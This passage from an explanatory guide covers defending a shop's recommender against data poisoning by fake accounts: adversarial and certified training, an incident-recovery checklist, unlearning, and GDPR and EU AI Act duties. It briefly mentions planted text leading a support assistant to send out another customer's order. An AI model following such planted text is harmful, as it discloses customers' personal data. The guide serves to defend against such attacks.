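The shop should reserve stronger measures for groups of accounts with several independent signs of coordination, such as a shared payment card, matching purchase times and the same obscure target. A person should review those accounts before suspending them, and customers need a way to appeal. Staff should also check who is being flagged by mistake, because someone who navigates with assistive software might produce unusually regular clicks.

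The shop also should not punish a seller just because fake accounts promoted the seller's product. Otherwise, a rival could get the press removed by buying 100 fake ratings for it.

### Training that tolerates fake accounts

Some fakes will pass every filter, so the training method matters too. Adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances by creating them on purpose. One early version for recommenders, Adversarial Personalized Ranking, solves

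$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L(D\mid\theta)+\lambda L(D\mid\theta+\Delta)$$

where $D$ is the training data, $\theta$ holds the model's numbers, $\Delta$ is a small change to them and $\lambda$ sets how much the disturbed version counts. At each step, the software finds the small change that makes the recommendations worst, then adjusts the model so that it does well with and without that change. SharpAP, the 2026 attack that transfers better between recommenders, uses the same idea in reverse.

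The system can also disturb other things:

- Some methods add artificial attackers to the training data, so that the model learns to resist similar accounts.
- Others change product descriptions or images, which suits a shop that recommends from the text sellers write.
- Adversarial Poisoning Training is meant for data that already contains fakes. It adds a fixed number of helpful artificial users, whose ratings reduce the model's overall error, to counterbalance the harmful ones.
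- A newer method, VAT, takes into account that some users are more vulnerable to an attack than others.

All of these methods can reduce an attack's effect in tests, but none guarantees a limit on that effect. If a product has few genuine ratings, 100 fake ones may move its numbers much further than the small changes the model was trained on.

**A provable limit**

Certified training gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. That size is not always measured in fake accounts. The example in Zhang and colleagues' survey is a guarantee for factorisation machines, which are models that combine pairs of yes-or-no features. This guarantee starts from a trained model and one input, so it suits attacks that alter features better than attacks that add many new users.

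A shop can limit the influence of fake accounts with a voting system. It divides its customers into $k$ groups using a fixed rule based on the account number, and trains a separate recommender on each group. Each recommender then uses a customer's history to vote for ten products, and the shop recommends the ten with the most votes to that customer.

One fake account belongs to one group, so it can corrupt only one recommender. That recommender can give the press one extra vote and take one away from the product in tenth place. If the tenth product has $v_{10}$ votes without an attack and the press has $v_p$, the press can't enter the list as long as the number of fake accounts $m$ satisfies

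$$m<\frac{v_{10}-v_p}{2}$$

If there are 1,000 recommenders, and 180 vote for the tenth product and 20 for the press, the limit is 80. So 79 or fewer fake customers can't get the press into this customer's list, whatever they buy.

However, each recommender learns from only 200 customers, so its suggestions will probably be poor. With 20 recommenders, each would learn from 10,000 customers, but the lead couldn't exceed 20 votes, so the guarantee couldn't cover ten fakes. To withstand 100 fakes, the shop needs more than 200 recommenders, each trained on fewer than 1,000 customers. The guarantee is also weaker for customers whose lists have closer votes.

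In 2023 Jinyuan Jia and co-workers published PORE, which trains many recommenders on random samples of users and combines their suggestions. It guarantees that a certain number of a user's original recommendations will remain if an attacker adds up to a given number of fake users. This is more useful against a saboteur who wants to ruin the recommendations than against a seller who wants to promote one product, because a guarantee that eight of ten recommendations will stay leaves two places that the seller's product could take.

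### Recovering from an attack

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the current model, its training data and the suspect accounts' sign-up details before suspending anyone. Record a checksum for each file and who made the copy.

2. Freeze retraining. The shop can keep selling with the last model it believes is clean. If planted text is involved, it should also stop the assistant from saving new memories.

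3. Compare the current model with a clean snapshot. Run both on the same customers and list the products that gained or lost the most places. The right snapshot predates the first suspicious rating, which may be weeks before anyone noticed a problem. If the date is unclear, staff can test the middle snapshot and keep halving the range. With 32 nightly copies, that takes about five comparisons, provided the effect didn't come and go.

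4. Remove the poisoned data, including its after-effects. Suppose 9,000 real customers saw the press because of the attack and 2% bought it. Those 180 purchases are genuine, but they exist because of the fakes, and the press had only six ratings before. If the shop deletes only the fake accounts, the press may stay near the top. The shop should leave out orders that began with a click on a poisoned recommendation, which it can do only if it logged those clicks.

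5. Retrain without that data, and put the new model through the same staged release as any other. The number of customers who see the press should return to its normal range.

6. Check whether the outputs revealed anything about people. Look at what the fake accounts bought and what the shop showed them. Accounts that bought only kitchenware and the press were probably there to promote it. Accounts that paired nicotine patches with an unrelated product, or copied one customer's history, suggest an attempt to learn what someone bought. The planted-customer test can then show how much such accounts could have learned.

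Machine unlearning is an alternative to full retraining. One exact method trains separate models on separate groups of records and retrains only the groups that contained the records being removed. This saves a lot of work when one customer asks for deletion but may save none after an attack. If 100 fake records are spread at random over 20 groups, the chance that a given group contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the shop will probably have to retrain every group.

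Approximate methods adjust the finished model to cancel the effect of certain records. They take less computation than retraining, but it is hard to confirm that they worked. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and co-workers found that the methods they tested didn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning, even when the poisoned records had been identified. A shop that retrains its recommender every night has little reason to take that risk. It can also rebuild its support assistant by fine-tuning the original downloaded model again on clean data.

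### When poisoning is a personal data breach

If the shop serves customers in the EU, an attack may create duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Personal data breaches* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives the legal definition of a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Altering data is enough, even if nobody outside the company reads it, and the EDPB calls this an integrity breach.

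A personal data breach also requires a failure of security. Unlawful processing alone doesn't qualify, as the legal commentary *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* explains. The table applies these tests to the shop, though a regulator might judge some cases differently.

| What happened | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| Invented accounts promoted the press | Probably not, if the attack changed no real person's record and revealed nothing |
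| An attacker logged in as real customers and added false purchases | Yes, because it involved unauthorised access and alteration |
| Fake accounts revealed who had bought nicotine patches | Probably, as unauthorised disclosure |
| Planted text made the assistant send out another customer's order | Yes, as unauthorised disclosure |

The first case is more complicated if the shop stores inferred interests. Suppose the poisoned recommender labels 9,000 real people as keen on garlic. Those labels are part of their customer records, so the attack has arguably altered personal data. It is also debatable whether opening fake accounts through the normal sign-up form is a breach of security. None of the examples in the EDPB's guide involves poisoning. The shop should write down its reasoning and get legal advice if the labels could harm anyone.

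As of December 2026, a company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach if the breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the shop establishes at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that an attacker altered real accounts, it has until 10 a.m. on Friday. It can send what it knows by then and add details later, and it must explain any delay beyond the deadline. If the risk is high, it must also tell the affected people as soon as possible. The shop must record every breach in an internal register, including those it doesn't have to report.

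In the patch case, the shop might well need to tell customers, because a purchase can reveal something about a person's health. If the shop doesn't know which of its 400 patch buyers the attacker identified, it may have to consider warning all of them.

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and a focus on higher-risk breaches (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but Parliament still had to settle its own before talks could begin (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). As of November, no right or obligation had changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

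### The EU AI Act and NIST's advice

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning), as well as attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. The 180 purchases of the press are an example of such a feedback loop.

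Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't cover every recommender. The Act lists the main high-risk uses in Annex III, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex III doesn't list ordinary product recommendation. A system that decides whether a customer may pay in instalments could be high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. The employment category includes systems that target job ads, so ad networks have reason to check whether theirs are covered.

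The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance that also covers ordinary recommenders. Its advice on poisoning includes restricting access to training data, cleaning and validating that data, and recording where a dataset came from and whether anyone has altered it. It also discusses robust training, including combining several models' outputs by vote. NIST describes targeted poisoning as especially hard to defend against and warns that defences can make a model less accurate.
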